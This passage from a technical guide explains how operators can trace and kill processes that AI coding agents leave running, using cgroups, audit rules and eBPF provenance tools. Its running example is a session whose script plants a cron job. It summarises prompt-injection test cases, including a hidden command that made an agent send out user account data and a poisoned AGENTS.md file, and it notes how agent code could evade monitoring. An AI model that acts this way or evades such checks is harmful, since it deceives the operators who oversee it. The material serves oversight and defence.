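An agent, though, types `python3 bench.py` without `opentelemetry-instrument`, so the operator has to set `PYTHONPATH` for the whole sandbox or find some other way to intervene in every process. Child processes are a further problem. *Opentelemetry自动注入机制*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of the source code, quotes a comment that the start-up module deliberately prevents Python subprocesses from being instrumented. If current versions still do this, `bench.py` would be traced but `upload.py` would not.

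The OpenTelemetry Injector does not depend on the command line. The operator adds the path of this small shared library to `/etc/ld.so.preload`, and Linux then loads it into every dynamically linked program. According to OpenTelemetry, the Injector first identifies the C library that the new process uses. It then finds that library's functions for reading and setting environment variables, and adds the options for Node.js, Java or .NET before the runtime reads them. If any of these lookups fails, the Injector stops and lets the program run normally.

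Python support is off by default, a serious drawback for agents that write much of their code in Python. To turn it on, the operator has to supply the Python packages and name them in the configuration, and OpenTelemetry warns that they may conflict with packages the program needs. The Injector also writes its error messages to the program's error output, where an agent could mistake them for a fault in its script. Setting the Injector's log level to `none` prevents this.

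The 43 requests that `bench.py` sends would produce spans if Python were enabled, instrumentation for `httpx` were installed and a collector were reachable. The 20 requests from `upload.py` would too, if it uses a supported library. The two cron scripts would also load the instrumentation, because the preload file applies to the whole machine.

Those spans may still lack a link to the session. The Injector's documented steps do not include reading `TRACEPARENT`, and a request span with no parent starts a trace of its own, so the 43 requests could show up as 43 unrelated traces. An operator can add the missing step to the Python start-up module, after the code that sets up tracing:

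```python
import os
from opentelemetry import context, propagate

context.attach(propagate.extract({"traceparent": os.environ.get("TRACEPARENT", "")}))
```

This makes the tool span an ancestor of every span in the script's main thread. It has no effect on the cron scripts, which have no `TRACEPARENT` to read.

For those, the operator can use resource attributes, which are fixed values that a process attaches to all its spans. The Injector reads default settings from a file, including the collector's address and `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES`. If each sandbox serves one session, the platform can write `session.id=S17` into that file when it creates the sandbox, and the 03:00 job's spans will carry the right session ID. If several sessions share a machine, one file can't identify them all, so the shell wrapper has to set the attribute for each command.

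### Where inheritance stops

Both the variable and the start-up code fail in some ordinary situations:

| Situation | `TRACEPARENT` | Start-up instrumentation |
|---|---|---|
| Statically linked program, which includes its own copy of the C library | Arrives, but usually nothing reads it | The Injector does not load |
| Program started with a new or empty environment | Does not arrive | Loads from the preload file, but not from a variable |
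| Command run as another user through `sudo` | Usually does not arrive, because `sudo` resets most variables | Same as above |
| Command run on another machine through `ssh` | Arrives only if the settings at both ends allow it | Loads only if the other machine has it installed |
| Long-lived process | Arrives, then goes out of date | Loads, but keeps the old parent |

Compiled Go programs are often statically linked, so a tool that an agent writes in Go instead of Python can run without instrumentation. An empty environment is also common in harmless code. Python's `subprocess.run` replaces the whole environment if the caller passes an `env` argument, so a script that passes only a language setting drops every other variable.

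The case in the last row creates a wrong link, which is worse than a missing one. Suppose an agent starts a web server in its third tool call and uses it in its ninth. The server still has the `TRACEPARENT` of the third call, so it attributes its work for the ninth call to the third. MCP servers in Claude Code have a similar problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the user clears the session, Bash commands get a new session ID, but a server running as a local subprocess keeps the one it started with.

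A server that handles many requests should therefore read the trace context from each request, where MCP reserves a place for it, and use the environment only for work it does during startup. GitLab lists the equivalent problem for retried jobs, where a cached value would attach the second attempt to the first attempt's span. Its remedy is to generate a new value for every attempt.

### Reading the variable from outside

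An inherited variable is also useful when the program ignores it. Linux exposes the environment that each process started with in a file, `/proc/<process ID>/environ`, which the same user or an administrator can normally read. Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` in every shell subprocess, and Anthropic's description of the variable does not make it depend on tracing. An administrator can list a session's processes with one command, putting the real session ID in place of `S17`:

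```bash
sudo grep -lszx "CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID=S17" /proc/[0-9]*/environ
```

During the benchmark runs, the command finds the shell, `bench.py` and whichever `./bench` process is running. After the tool call ends, it finds `upload.py`. Following parent IDs fails for that script because its parent is now a system program, but the scan still works because the script's environment has not changed.

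The scan finds only processes that are still running, so it is more useful for stopping a session than for working out what happened in it. A process can also start another between the scan and the kill, so the operator should repeat both steps until the scan finds nothing.

Jenkins, a widely used server for building and testing software, has long relied on this method. Builds often leave test servers and other background processes behind, and these can occupy ports or memory that the next build needs. Jenkins' *ProcessTreeKiller* describes the solution, which dates from version 1.260:

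1. Jenkins sets a specific environment variable in the process that runs the build.
2. The build's child processes inherit it without any change to their code.
3. When a user stops the build, Jenkins lists all processes on the machine together with their environment variables.
4. It kills each one that has the variable.

Others have reused the idea. OW2 ProActive's *process-tree-killer* is a Java library extracted from the Jenkins code. A clean-up script from Apache checks the build number in the environment of every process that the Jenkins user owns, and kills those left over from other builds.

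For Pipeline, its newer type of job, Jenkins replaced the single value per job with a random value for each block of steps that runs on a machine, so it can clean up after one block without affecting the others. `TRACEPARENT` allows the same for agents. Its span ID differs between tool calls, so an operator can stop one call's processes while the session continues.

The method depends on the operating system reporting a process's actual environment variables. A Jenkins bug report describes a failure under Cygwin, which provides Unix tools on Windows. Cygwin keeps its variables in its own memory, so a program started from its shell appeared to have only four variables, none of them the marker.

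The best-known weakness of this method is that a job can change the variable. Jenkins documents this as a way for builds to leave a service running, which is reasonable when colleagues write the jobs. An agent's sandbox needs more caution. Generated code may drop the variable by accident when it builds a new environment, and code that should not be running can also change or remove it. Any process can also copy another session's value, so a match is strong evidence but not proof.

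Control groups, which the kernel uses to group processes, don't depend on environment variables. Until they are in place, the operator of a sandbox that serves one session can run the scan with `-L` instead of `-l` to list the processes that lack the session ID. At 03:00 in S17, that list would contain cron and whichever of `rerun.py` and `plot.py` was running.

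## Recording every process inside the sandbox

An environment variable identifies a process only as long as no program drops or changes it. The kernel records every process without relying on the code. How well that record explains a session depends mainly on whether sessions share a sandbox, the restricted environment in which an agent's code runs.

If a sandbox holds a single session, every process in it belongs to that session. In S17, this covers all 10 processes, including the two cron jobs, because cron runs inside the sandbox. On a shared machine, one cron serves every session, so the operator has to trace each process to its session individually.

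A session may use several sandboxes, but two sessions should never use the same one, even at different times. A background process left over from the earlier session would appear to belong to the later one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends a short-lived sandbox for each session because leftovers can also contaminate later work. Its sample sandbox is named `session-7f3a`. The paper proposes a design for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. A container is a group of processes that has its own files and process numbering but shares the host's kernel.

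The main drawback is start-up time. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 144 coding tasks that Claude Code carried out in containers. Preparing the container and starting the agent took 31–48% of each task's total time, and the container images averaged 3.5 GB. Podala Narasimha suggests keeping a pool of already-started sandboxes. Operators who still have to share a machine can give each session its own control group, or cgroup, which child processes join automatically. For S17, the cgroup would cover 8 of the 10 processes, because cron would be outside it.

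### Why parent process IDs are not enough

Suppose the platform runs S17 on a shared machine in a cgroup named `/agents/S17`. The shell has process ID 412, `bench.py` has 413 and `upload.py` has 431.

1. `bench.py` starts `upload.py`. The kernel records 413 as the parent of 431 and puts 431 in the same cgroup as 413.
2. `bench.py` prints "benchmark complete" and exits, which leaves 431 without a parent.
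3. The kernel looks for the nearest living subreaper among the ancestors of 431, finds none and makes process 1 the parent.
4. The shell exits and the harness closes its span. `upload.py` is still sending requests.

An administrator who now looks up process 431 gets this:

```
$ grep PPid /proc/431/status
PPid:   1
$ cat /proc/431/cgroup
0::/agents/S17
```

The parent ID leads to the system's first process, which is an ancestor of everything on the machine. The cgroup still leads to S17.

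The Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* describes the adoption rule in step 3. Kerrisk explains in *pid_namespaces.7* that inside a container with its own process numbering, the container's process 1 adopts the orphan instead. The orphan therefore stays in the container's process tree.

Operators can have a small supervisor program start each harness and register as a subreaper. The supervisor then adopts the session's orphans, so following parent IDs leads to the right session again. The kernel also notifies the supervisor when an orphan ends. But the supervisor has to keep running until every process it watches has ended, and the link from `upload.py` to `bench.py` is still lost.

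Cgroup membership survives because the kernel sets it when a process is born and leaves it alone when the parent dies. According to Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, moving a process to another group does not move the children it already has. The platform should therefore put the harness in the group before the harness starts anything:

```bash
CG=/sys/fs/cgroup/agents/S17
mkdir -p "$CG"
sh -c 'echo $$ > "$1/cgroup.procs" && exec start-harness' sh "$CG"
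```

Here a shell writes its own process ID into the group, then replaces itself with the harness, which keeps the same ID. `start-harness` is a placeholder for the platform's own command.

The agent's code should not be able to leave the group. An ordinary user can move a process only with write access to the `cgroup.procs` files of both the destination group and the nearest common ancestor of the source and destination. If only an administrator can write to `/agents`, the session's processes therefore stay inside S17. File permissions do not restrict root, though, and `bench.py` must be running as root if it can write to `/etc/cron.d`. Code that needs root should run in a container with its own cgroup namespace, on a host that mounts the cgroup file system with the `nsdelegate` option. The kernel then blocks attempts to move processes across the namespace boundary.

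### Listing and killing everything in a session

Each cgroup is a directory, and an operator controls it by reading and writing small files. The current edition of the reference, Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, describes four that matter here:

| File | What it does |
|---|---|
| `cgroup.procs` | Lists the IDs of the group's living processes, one per line |
| `cgroup.events` | Shows `populated 1` while the group or any subgroup has a living process, and `frozen 1` once a freeze is complete |
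| `cgroup.freeze` | Pauses every process in the group and its subgroups when someone writes `1` |
| `cgroup.kill` | Kills every process in the group and its subgroups when someone writes `1` |

To stop a session and keep a list of what was running, an administrator can combine them:

```bash
echo 1 > "$CG/cgroup.freeze"
until grep -q "frozen 1" "$CG/cgroup.events"; do sleep 0.1; done

for p in $(find "$CG" -name cgroup.procs -exec cat {} +); do
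    echo "$p $(tr '\0' ' ' < /proc/$p/cmdline)"
done > S17-processes.txt

echo 1 > "$CG/cgroup.kill"
until grep -q "populated 0" "$CG/cgroup.events"; do sleep 0.1; done
```

The freeze keeps processes from starting others or exiting while the loop writes the list. The loop searches subgroups because a group's `cgroup.procs` file doesn't list their members. The kill works on frozen processes and also ends any child forked while it runs, so the operator doesn't have to repeat it, as they would if they found processes by scanning environment variables.

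`cgroup.kill` is fairly recent. Brauner (2021) documented it in *docs/cgroup*, in a kernel change proposed in May 2021. On an older kernel without it, an administrator can freeze the group and kill each listed process.

The `populated` value is also useful when nothing has gone wrong. The kernel sends a notification when the value changes, so a platform can wait for the notification instead of checking repeatedly. If the value is still 1 after the harness has exited, a process from the session is still running. For S17 on the shared machine, that would be `upload.py`.

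### Recorders for processes that have already ended

The cgroup files list only running processes, and the six `./bench` processes have exited by the time anyone reads them. Polling, or reading the files repeatedly, can still miss short processes. If a script runs six 40-millisecond commands one after another, they take 240 milliseconds in total. A tool that polls once a second has a 24% chance of catching one of them and can't catch more than one.

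A complete record needs the kernel to report each process as it starts or ends. Linux has two built-in ways to do this, process accounting and the audit system. Newer recorders such as Tetragon and Falco use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. Because containers share the host's kernel, one eBPF recorder on the host covers every container on it.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Cost |
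|---|---|---|---|
| Polling the process list | Full details of living processes | Processes that start and end between two readings | Rises with the polling rate |
| Process accounting | Name, user, times and exit status | Arguments, and anything still running | 64 bytes per process |
| Linux audit | Arguments, parent and login session | Records that don't fit in the queue | A check on every system call by every program |
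| Tetragon | Arguments, parent, start time and container | Events lost under heavy load | Rises with the number of events |
| Falco | System calls that match its rules | Events lost when a buffer is full | Rises with all system calls on the host |

**Process accounting** is the oldest of these and has the least overhead. The kernel appends a fixed record to a file when a process terminates. *acct(5)* in the Linux man-pages lists the record's fields, which include a command name of at most 16 characters but no arguments. For S17, the file would contain six entries named `bench` and four named `python3`, but it would not show which script each Python process ran. A server that the agent leaves running does not appear until it stops.

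Version 3 of the process accounting format adds the process ID and parent ID. But the kernel fills in the parent ID when the process ends, so the entry for `upload.py` lists the process that adopted it rather than `bench.py`, which started it. Process accounting therefore gives a good independent count of the processes that ran, but it doesn't reliably show what started them.

**The Linux audit system** writes a record whenever a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel, matches a rule. This rule records every program start on a 64-bit machine:

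```
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -S execveat -k agent-exec
```

The records include each process's arguments, so a reader can tell `bench.py` from `upload.py`. They also include the user ID of the original login (`auid`) and the login session number, both of which child processes inherit. If the platform starts each harness in a new login session, the session number works as a session label in every record. An administrator can make the `auid` unchangeable with `--loginuid-immutable`, although Linux man-pages' *auditctl(8)* warns that this causes problems in some containers.

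A rule that records program starts misses any process that forks but never calls exec, because that process runs the same program as its parent and produces no exec event. Worker processes, such as the four that `check.py` started, often work this way. Process accounting records them with a flag for "fork, but no exec", so comparing its total with the audit log's reveals the gap.

Audit rules also slow the whole machine, because the kernel evaluates them for every system call by every program, including those unrelated to any agent. The man page recommends combining rules where possible.

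**Tetragon** records process starts and exits without any configuration. Tetragon's *Process lifecycle* lists what a start event includes: the program, its arguments, its parent, the start time and the Kubernetes pod (the unit that holds one or more containers). The pod makes these events useful for agents. If each session has its own pod, every start event identifies the session's sandbox, and the platform needs only a table that matches pods to sessions.

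**Falco** covers a wider range of system calls and raises an alert when one matches a rule. This suits security monitoring, but tracing lineage mostly requires process starts and exits, which are a small fraction of a busy machine's activity. Recording fewer other kinds of event leaves more room for them.

### Reused process IDs

Linux reuses process IDs, so an investigator who joins two logs by process ID alone may attribute one session's web request to another session's process. With a limit of 32,768 IDs, a traditional default, a host that starts 100 processes a second goes through all of them in about five and a half minutes. Even a single read of `cgroup.procs` can be affected, because the kernel may reuse an ID during the read.

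A start time solves most of this, because two processes with the same number cannot have started at the same moment on the same machine. Tetragon builds its process identifier, `exec_id`, on this principle. A sample event in Tetragon's *Advanced Process execution* contains a string that decodes to:

```
kind-control-plane:16664028108371:36499
```

Tetragon builds each process's `exec_id` from the machine's name, a kernel clock reading in nanoseconds, and the process ID. Each event also carries the parent's identifier. In the sample from Tetragon's *Execution Monitoring*, a process started by a shell has a `parent_exec_id` that matches the shell's `exec_id`. An investigator can follow these links even after the kernel has reused the process IDs.

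Elastic's *Process Fields*, part of a shared format for security logs, says that giving each process a globally unique identifier is common practice for the same reason. Operators who write their own recorder can build one from the machine's name, its boot ID, the process ID and the process's start time.

### Lost events

Every event recorder holds records in a buffer or queue until another program reads them. If events arrive faster than that program can read them, some are lost. This can happen during a busy test suite or compilation, which produces events in bursts.

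The audit system's queue holds only 64 records by default, and bursts can overrun it, according to Grubb's *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)*. When the queue is full, the kernel waits for space, for up to a minute by default. If the queue is still full after that, a failure setting determines whether the kernel stays silent, prints a warning (the default) or halts the machine. A larger queue helps but can still lose records. A Red Hat support page on "backlog limit exceeded" messages shows a system with a limit of 65,536 that had lost 126,533,574 records.

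Falco's buffer can overflow too. Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events* lists four responses: ignore the loss, log it, raise an alert or exit. For lineage, an alert is the best choice, because exiting stops the recording for every session on the host. In one support thread, a user's machine was producing over 21 million events a second, and a reply on the Falco project's page said the tool could not yet handle that rate. Filtering inside the kernel reduces the load, but the Falco project notes that it can slow the application, because the filter runs as part of the application's system calls.

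Both tools count the records they lose, and an operator should store that count with each session's data. For the audit system, `auditctl -s` shows the running total under `lost`. If the total is the same when a session opens and closes, that session lost no records to a full queue. If it has gone up by 12, up to 12 records are missing, but they may belong to any session that was running at the time, so the operator should mark all of those sessions as possibly incomplete.

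### Why the host records little inside a virtual machine

Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a serious kernel bug could let an agent's code escape. Many operators therefore run generated code behind an extra layer of isolation. Podala Narasimha describes two options for Kubernetes, gVisor and Kata Containers. Both make sandboxes safer but hide their processes from a recorder on the host.

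gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. When `bench.py` asks to start `./bench`, gVisor handles the request itself, and the host's kernel runs no exec for `./bench`. The host's recorder logs gVisor's own processes and the requests gVisor makes to the host. To get the rest, the operator has to turn on gVisor's own trace points for process starts and exits, and send their output to a monitor outside the sandbox. gVisor also slows down programs that make many system calls. Podala Narasimha doesn't measure by how much.

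Kata Containers puts each pod in a small virtual machine with its own guest kernel. To the host, the virtual machine is one process, and the guest's process list is data in that process's memory. When `bench.py` forks, the guest kernel creates the new process without involving the host's kernel. A recorder on the host can log when the machine started and stopped, how much processor time it used and what traffic it sent. For S17, it would log one process instead of 10.

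The solution is to build a recorder into the guest's system image and have it send each event out of the guest immediately, so that the record remains after the machine is gone. Code running as root in the guest could stop the recorder, accidentally or deliberately. The host can detect this if the recorder sends it a regular signal. If the signal stops while the machine keeps running, the process record is incomplete from that point on.

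When the host shuts down a session's virtual machine, every process inside it ends, whether or not it was recorded. One virtual machine per session may therefore be enough for an operator who is mainly worried about leftover processes. Reconstructing what happened also requires the recorder in the guest.

### AgentSight: linking processes to the model's responses

A process record shows that `./bench 3` ran, but not why. The harness trace contains the model's reasons only if the harness has tracing and someone has turned it on. AgentSight, the kernel-level tool from 2025, obtains both halves from outside the agent:

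1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic, in libraries such as OpenSSL. It copies the agent's prompts before encryption and the model's responses after decryption.
2. Another eBPF program records process starts, file openings and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only those of the agent and its descendants.
3. A program outside the kernel joins the two streams and reduces them to a shorter trace.
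4. A second language model reads that trace in the role of a security analyst, and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues combine three kinds of evidence for the join in step 3. Process lineage links an event to the agent through a chain of process starts. Timing links the event to a model response if the event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Argument matching looks for the same file name, web address or command in the response and in the system call.

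In S17, lineage would connect all six `./bench` processes to the agent but not to a particular response. Argument matching would help, because the model wrote `./bench` into the script. The time window would match at most the first one or two processes of a 90-second run. It would miss even those if the user took three seconds to approve the command, as in the earlier `check.py` trace, because the shell would start long after the window had closed. The cron jobs descend from cron instead of the agent, so the filter would discard them.

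The speed test used Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs each with AgentSight and three without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's figure of less than 3% is the average of the three tasks, and two of them were above it. The differences are also small compared with the normal variation in an agent's work. In the AgentCgroup study, the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds on three attempts. The 1.1 seconds that AgentSight appeared to add to code writing could easily be due to chance, and the paper doesn't report the spread of its runs. A large slowdown on such tasks is therefore unlikely, but the test can't show whether the true figure is nearer 1% or 5%. The test is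 also weak evidence about the slowdown on a host with dozens of busy agents.

To test the join, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page, where a hidden command made it read the system's list of user accounts and send the list to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the chain from the first page request to the final upload. It merged 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack.

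That reduction leaves much less to read, but it doesn't show whether the trace is accurate. The paper doesn't report how many of the 521 events the tool linked to the right response. It also gives no such count for two other cases, an agent stuck repeating a failed search and a team of six agents with 3,153 merged events. An operator can treat AgentSight's links as good leads, but before relying on them to prove which response caused a process, someone should run a script with known effects and count the errors.

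Later work has added more measurements of speed than of accuracy. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on following work that outlives the process tree, reports slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% from running AgentSight five times on similar tasks. Cui and colleagues measured slowdowns of 0.2–3.5% for their own recorder, Agent-Warden. Both sets of results are close to the original ones.

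*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) provides a larger dataset, which pairs kernel traces with agent transcripts for 4,047 sessions. The study uses them to compare how well each kind of record reveals attacks, rather than to determine which response a process came from. A test of attribution would need paired records like these, but someone would still have to establish the correct links between processes and responses.

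### From the session to the tool call

Running each session in its own sandbox lets an operator trace an effect to a session, but not to a tool call. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) argues more generally that isolation alone does not attribute an effect to the process responsible. It proposes a runtime through which the agent must request every action, and which records each request before carrying it out. This requires building the agent on the new runtime, but an operator with an existing harness can get most of the same attribution by recording process starts or using cgroups.

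Many harnesses start a new shell for each command. A recorder that logs each process's parent when the process starts will then show each tool call as a direct child of the harness, with the command in its arguments. That child's descendants all belong to the same call. The investigator matches the child to a tool span by command text and start time. This matching fails if two identical commands run at once, or if the harness keeps one shell open and sends every command to it.

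Giving each tool call its own cgroup identifies which call a process belongs to without guessing. AgentCgroup's prototype, which extends AgentSight, does this to control memory use. Without any changes to the harness, a wrapper intercepts each `bash -c` command, creates a temporary subgroup, moves the command into it and deletes the subgroup when the command ends. Shell commands in that study averaged 4 to 6 seconds, so the time needed to create a subgroup hardly matters.

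The wrapper that logs `TRACEPARENT` for Claude Code can do the same in a few lines:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
CALL=/sys/fs/cgroup/agents/S17/call-$(date +%s)-$$
mkdir "$CALL"
echo $$ > "$CALL/cgroup.procs"
echo "$(stat -c %i "$CALL") $TRACEPARENT" >> /var/log/calls.log
exec bash -c "$1"
```

`stat` prints the directory's inode number, which is also the cgroup ID that an eBPF program can read for any process. Each log line therefore links that ID to the span of one tool call. If the recorder includes the cgroup ID in its events, every process in the call can be traced to that span, even if it ended within milliseconds.

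If a platform sets memory limits for each call, the harness has to move into a subgroup too, because the kernel does not let a group hold processes of its own while it divides memory among its subgroups.

Subgroups also show which tool call left a process running. When the S17 call returns, its subgroup still shows `populated 1` because `upload.py` is running, and the platform can record this or kill that subgroup without ending the session. The kernel does not allow a cgroup to be deleted while it has a living process, so a wrapper that deletes subgroups automatically should log each failed deletion.

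The label for a tool call is weaker evidence than the label for a session because the wrapper runs as the agent's user. That user needs write access to the S17 directory, so it can move processes from one call's subgroup to another. It can't move them out of S17 as long as the administrator controls the parent directory. If attribution to the exact call matters, a separate service with administrator rights should create the subgroups.

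Some tools don't start a process. Claude Code's file-reading tool, for example, runs inside the harness, so its tool span is the right record of its work. A long-lived server's subgroup and `TRACEPARENT` identify only the call that started the server.

The two cron jobs have no subgroup because cron starts them without running the wrapper. If S17 has its own sandbox, the sandbox links `rerun.py` and `plot.py` to the session, but only the file that `bench.py` wrote in `/etc/cron.d` links them to a tool call.

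## Following work that continues outside the process tree

S17's scheduled job is outside the session's process tree because cron, which starts it, was running before the session began. The same thing happens whenever an agent's code hands work to a program that is already running, or leaves a file that another program acts on later.

### Programs that start work for others

Cron is a daemon, a program that runs permanently in the background. According to its manual page, *cron(8)*, it loads the tables of scheduled jobs into memory and picks up changes without a restart, either by checking the files every minute or by using inotify, a kernel facility that reports changes to files. `bench.py` therefore saves a file without ever contacting cron, and cron loads it within about a minute.

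A program can use `systemd-run` to have the service manager systemd run a command immediately. The command runs in what *systemd-run(1)* calls a "clean and detached execution environment", with the service manager as its parent. It doesn't inherit the caller's environment variables, and by default a system-wide service goes into `system.slice` instead of the session's cgroup. In that case, an investigator can't use ancestry, environment variables or cgroup membership to trace the command back to its caller.

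Platform developers who use `systemd-run` in their own tools can avoid this with two options. `--scope` keeps the command as a child of `systemd-run` with the caller's environment, and `--slice-inherit` keeps it in the caller's slice (systemd's term for a cgroup that holds other cgroups).

The container software Docker also works through a daemon. A program requests a container by sending a message to the daemon's socket, and the container's processes then descend from Docker's processes. According to Docker, the daemon normally runs as root, and only trusted users should control it.

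Build servers such as Jenkins often start a job when someone pushes a code change. If an agent pushed the change, the job descends from the build server rather than from the agent, and usually runs on another machine. "Labelling the machines and jobs a session starts" covers that case.

A file can also connect two sessions without any daemon. Many coding agents read project instructions from a file called `AGENTS.md` when they start. Suppose one session adds the line "run the full benchmark after every change" and a session the next day follows that instruction. The second session's trace correctly records the benchmark as its own tool call, but doesn't identify the session that added the line.

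### Why ancestry and timing fail for the 03:00 job

Suppose the tool call that ran `bench.py` lasted from 16:10:00 to 16:11:30, on a machine that many sessions share. At 03:00 the process tree looks like this, leaving out cron's helper processes:

```
cron
└── sh -c "python3 /work/rerun.py && python3 /work/plot.py"
    └── python3 /work/rerun.py
```

The job's parent processes lead back to cron and then to process 1. The record lists each parent correctly, but the job did not originate with any of them.

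Timing doesn't help either, because the job starts almost 11 hours after the tool call ended. AgentSight matches events to model responses within a window of half a second at most. An investigator could widen the window to 11 hours, but a platform that starts 600 tool calls an hour would have started about 6,500 in that time, and any of them could have written the schedule. By the second night, there would be almost 21,000 possible calls.

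One audit rule restores this particular link. It records every process that changes a file in cron's directory:

```
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/etc/cron.d -F perm=wa -k agent-cron
```

The record includes the process ID and login session, so it links the file to `bench.py` and S17. The file contains the command that cron ran, which links the file to the job. An operator of a shared machine should start with a rule like this because it adds little overhead, but it covers only directories someone thought of in advance. A project's build script or an `AGENTS.md` file can pass work on just as well, and these files can be anywhere on the disk.

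### Labels on files and sockets

A more general remedy is to label files and sockets as well as processes. A process with S17's label passes it to every file it writes, and any process that reads such a file receives the label. The 03:00 job therefore receives the label when it reads the file, however long ago the file was written.

The idea comes from research on whole-system provenance, a record of how every process on a machine has used every file, message and network connection. In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, Bates, Tian and colleagues describe LPM, a system that adds a recording point after each of Linux's more than 170 permission checks. Linux makes such a check before every security-sensitive operation, so the recording points cover all of these operations. One of the paper's example graphs shows a malicious program rewriting the administrator's cron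 table, the same kind of link as in S17. LPM slowed normal operation by as little as 2.7%.

CamFlow builds on LPM and similar systems. In *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017) explain that each kernel object can hold any number of numeric labels, and that the operator chooses which operations pass them on. Recording everything slowed kernel compilation by 2%, a simulated mail server by 11% and one database operation by 22%.

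Maintenance was a bigger obstacle than speed. Two of CamFlow's developers had worked on LPM and an older system, PASS, but abandoned both because they couldn't keep up with new kernel releases. PASS changed 87 existing kernel files and LPM 74, while CamFlow changed 9. But installing CamFlow still means building a custom kernel, which few operators of agent platforms will want to do. Newer tools use eBPF and run on an unmodified kernel.

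### AgentLoupe: a label for each new prompt

Older provenance systems can trace a cron job to the agent's process, but Bao and colleagues point out that these systems treat the whole session as one item. Their tool, AgentLoupe, instead starts from the model's traffic, which it reads at the encryption functions, as AgentSight does. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe assigns the sending thread a chain ID, a number higher than any it has assigned before.

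The chain ID then spreads by these rules:

- **Fork:** a child process receives its parent's label.
- **Write:** a file receives the label of the process that writes to it.
- **Open:** a process that opens a labelled file receives the file's label.
- **Execute:** a process that runs a labelled program file receives that file's label.
- **Socket transfer:** a process that connects or sends stores its label with the socket, and the process that receives the data gets the label.

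AgentLoupe attaches a file's label to its inode, the kernel's entry for the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove the label. Every event in the log has a chain ID, so nobody has to match events to prompts afterwards.

When a process encounters several labels, AgentLoupe uses guards to decide which one it keeps. An older label can't replace a newer one, and a label from another session can't replace the current session's. AgentLoupe still logs each rejected transfer as a link between the two chains. A new prompt starts a new chain even if the process has just picked up a label from a file. In the `AGENTS.md` example, the second session would get its own chain, with a link to the session that wrote the instruction.

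The speed test ran Claude Code on three tasks, five times per configuration:

| Task | No tool | AgentLoupe without label passing | Full AgentLoupe | Full slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a code repository | 167.14 s | 169.97 s | 174.65 s | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | 103.49 s | 108.40 s | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 23.00 s | 22.97 s | 24.78 s | 7.7% |

Compiling involves many file operations, and its entire slowdown comes from passing labels on. The paper reports averages without their spread, so the difference between 7.7% and 8.0% means little.

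Bao and colleagues also tested two cases that AgentSight can't follow. In one, an agent under an attacker's influence wrote a script and a cron entry. Cron later ran the script, which opened a network connection. The script's label connected all of this to the original request. The log's 165 entries, from five model interactions, were all in one chain, so an investigator who needs the exact response still has to read the chain's entries.

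In the other case, one session wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, and a later session carried it out after an ordinary user request. AgentLoupe used the file to link the two sessions' chains in a log of 126 entries.

### Agent-Warden: one mark for everything the agent influences

Cui and colleagues designed Agent-Warden for a narrower purpose. It doesn't read the model's traffic. The operator names the agent's process in advance, and the tool puts a yes-or-no mark on every process and regular file which that process influences. There are four rules:

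1. **Process to process:** a child inherits its parent's mark at fork, and a process keeps its mark when exec replaces its program.
2. **Process to file:** a successful write by a marked process marks the file. Renaming the file preserves the mark.
3. **File to process:** a process that successfully reads from a marked file receives the mark.
4. **Child to parent at exit:** when a marked child process ends, its parent receives the mark.

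Cui and colleagues express the rules in Boolean algebra. If 1 means marked and 0 unmarked, each event that passes marks on has a source and a target, and updates the target as follows:

`mark(target) = mark(target) OR mark(source)`

A process's mark can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so the process stays marked until it ends. For each event, Agent-Warden also sends a record of the source and target to a program outside the kernel, which assembles the records into a graph. An investigator works backwards through this graph to find the session, since the mark alone doesn't identify it.

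Agent-Warden can store process marks in two ways. Warden-Hash keeps them in a table indexed by process ID. This version suits older kernels, but the tool has to delete old entries itself and guard against reused IDs. Warden-Local attaches each mark to the kernel's own entry for the process or file, and the kernel discards the mark when it discards the entry.

The speed test repeated a short cycle 1,000 times: start a process, run a command, read and write a file, and rename it. Over 90 rounds, the average slowdowns and their standard deviations were:

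| Machine | Warden-Hash | Warden-Local |
|---|---|---|
| x86-64, 16 cores | 0.2% ± 1.2 | 1.1% ± 1.4 |
| ARM64, 8 cores | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 3.5% ± 0.4 |

On the larger machine, the variation between rounds exceeded the average slowdown for both versions. Operators can therefore choose by kernel version and reliability rather than speed. Comparing these slowdowns with AgentLoupe's 8.0% would be unfair because the tasks differed and AgentLoupe also records network activity and the model's traffic.

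### One chain under both sets of rules

Suppose S17 runs on a machine with one of these tools installed, and its prompt gets chain ID 71. The label would reach the scheduled job as follows:

| Event | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|
| The harness sends the prompt | The sending thread gets 71 | The harness already has the mark |
| The shell and `bench.py` start | Both inherit 71 | Both inherit the mark |
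| `bench.py` writes the cron file | The file gets 71 | The file gets the mark |
| Cron loads the file | Cron gets 71 when it opens the file | Cron gets the mark when it reads the file |
| Cron starts the job at 03:00 | The shell and `rerun.py` inherit 71 | Both inherit the mark |
| `rerun.py` ends | No change | Its parent shell gets the mark, which it already has |

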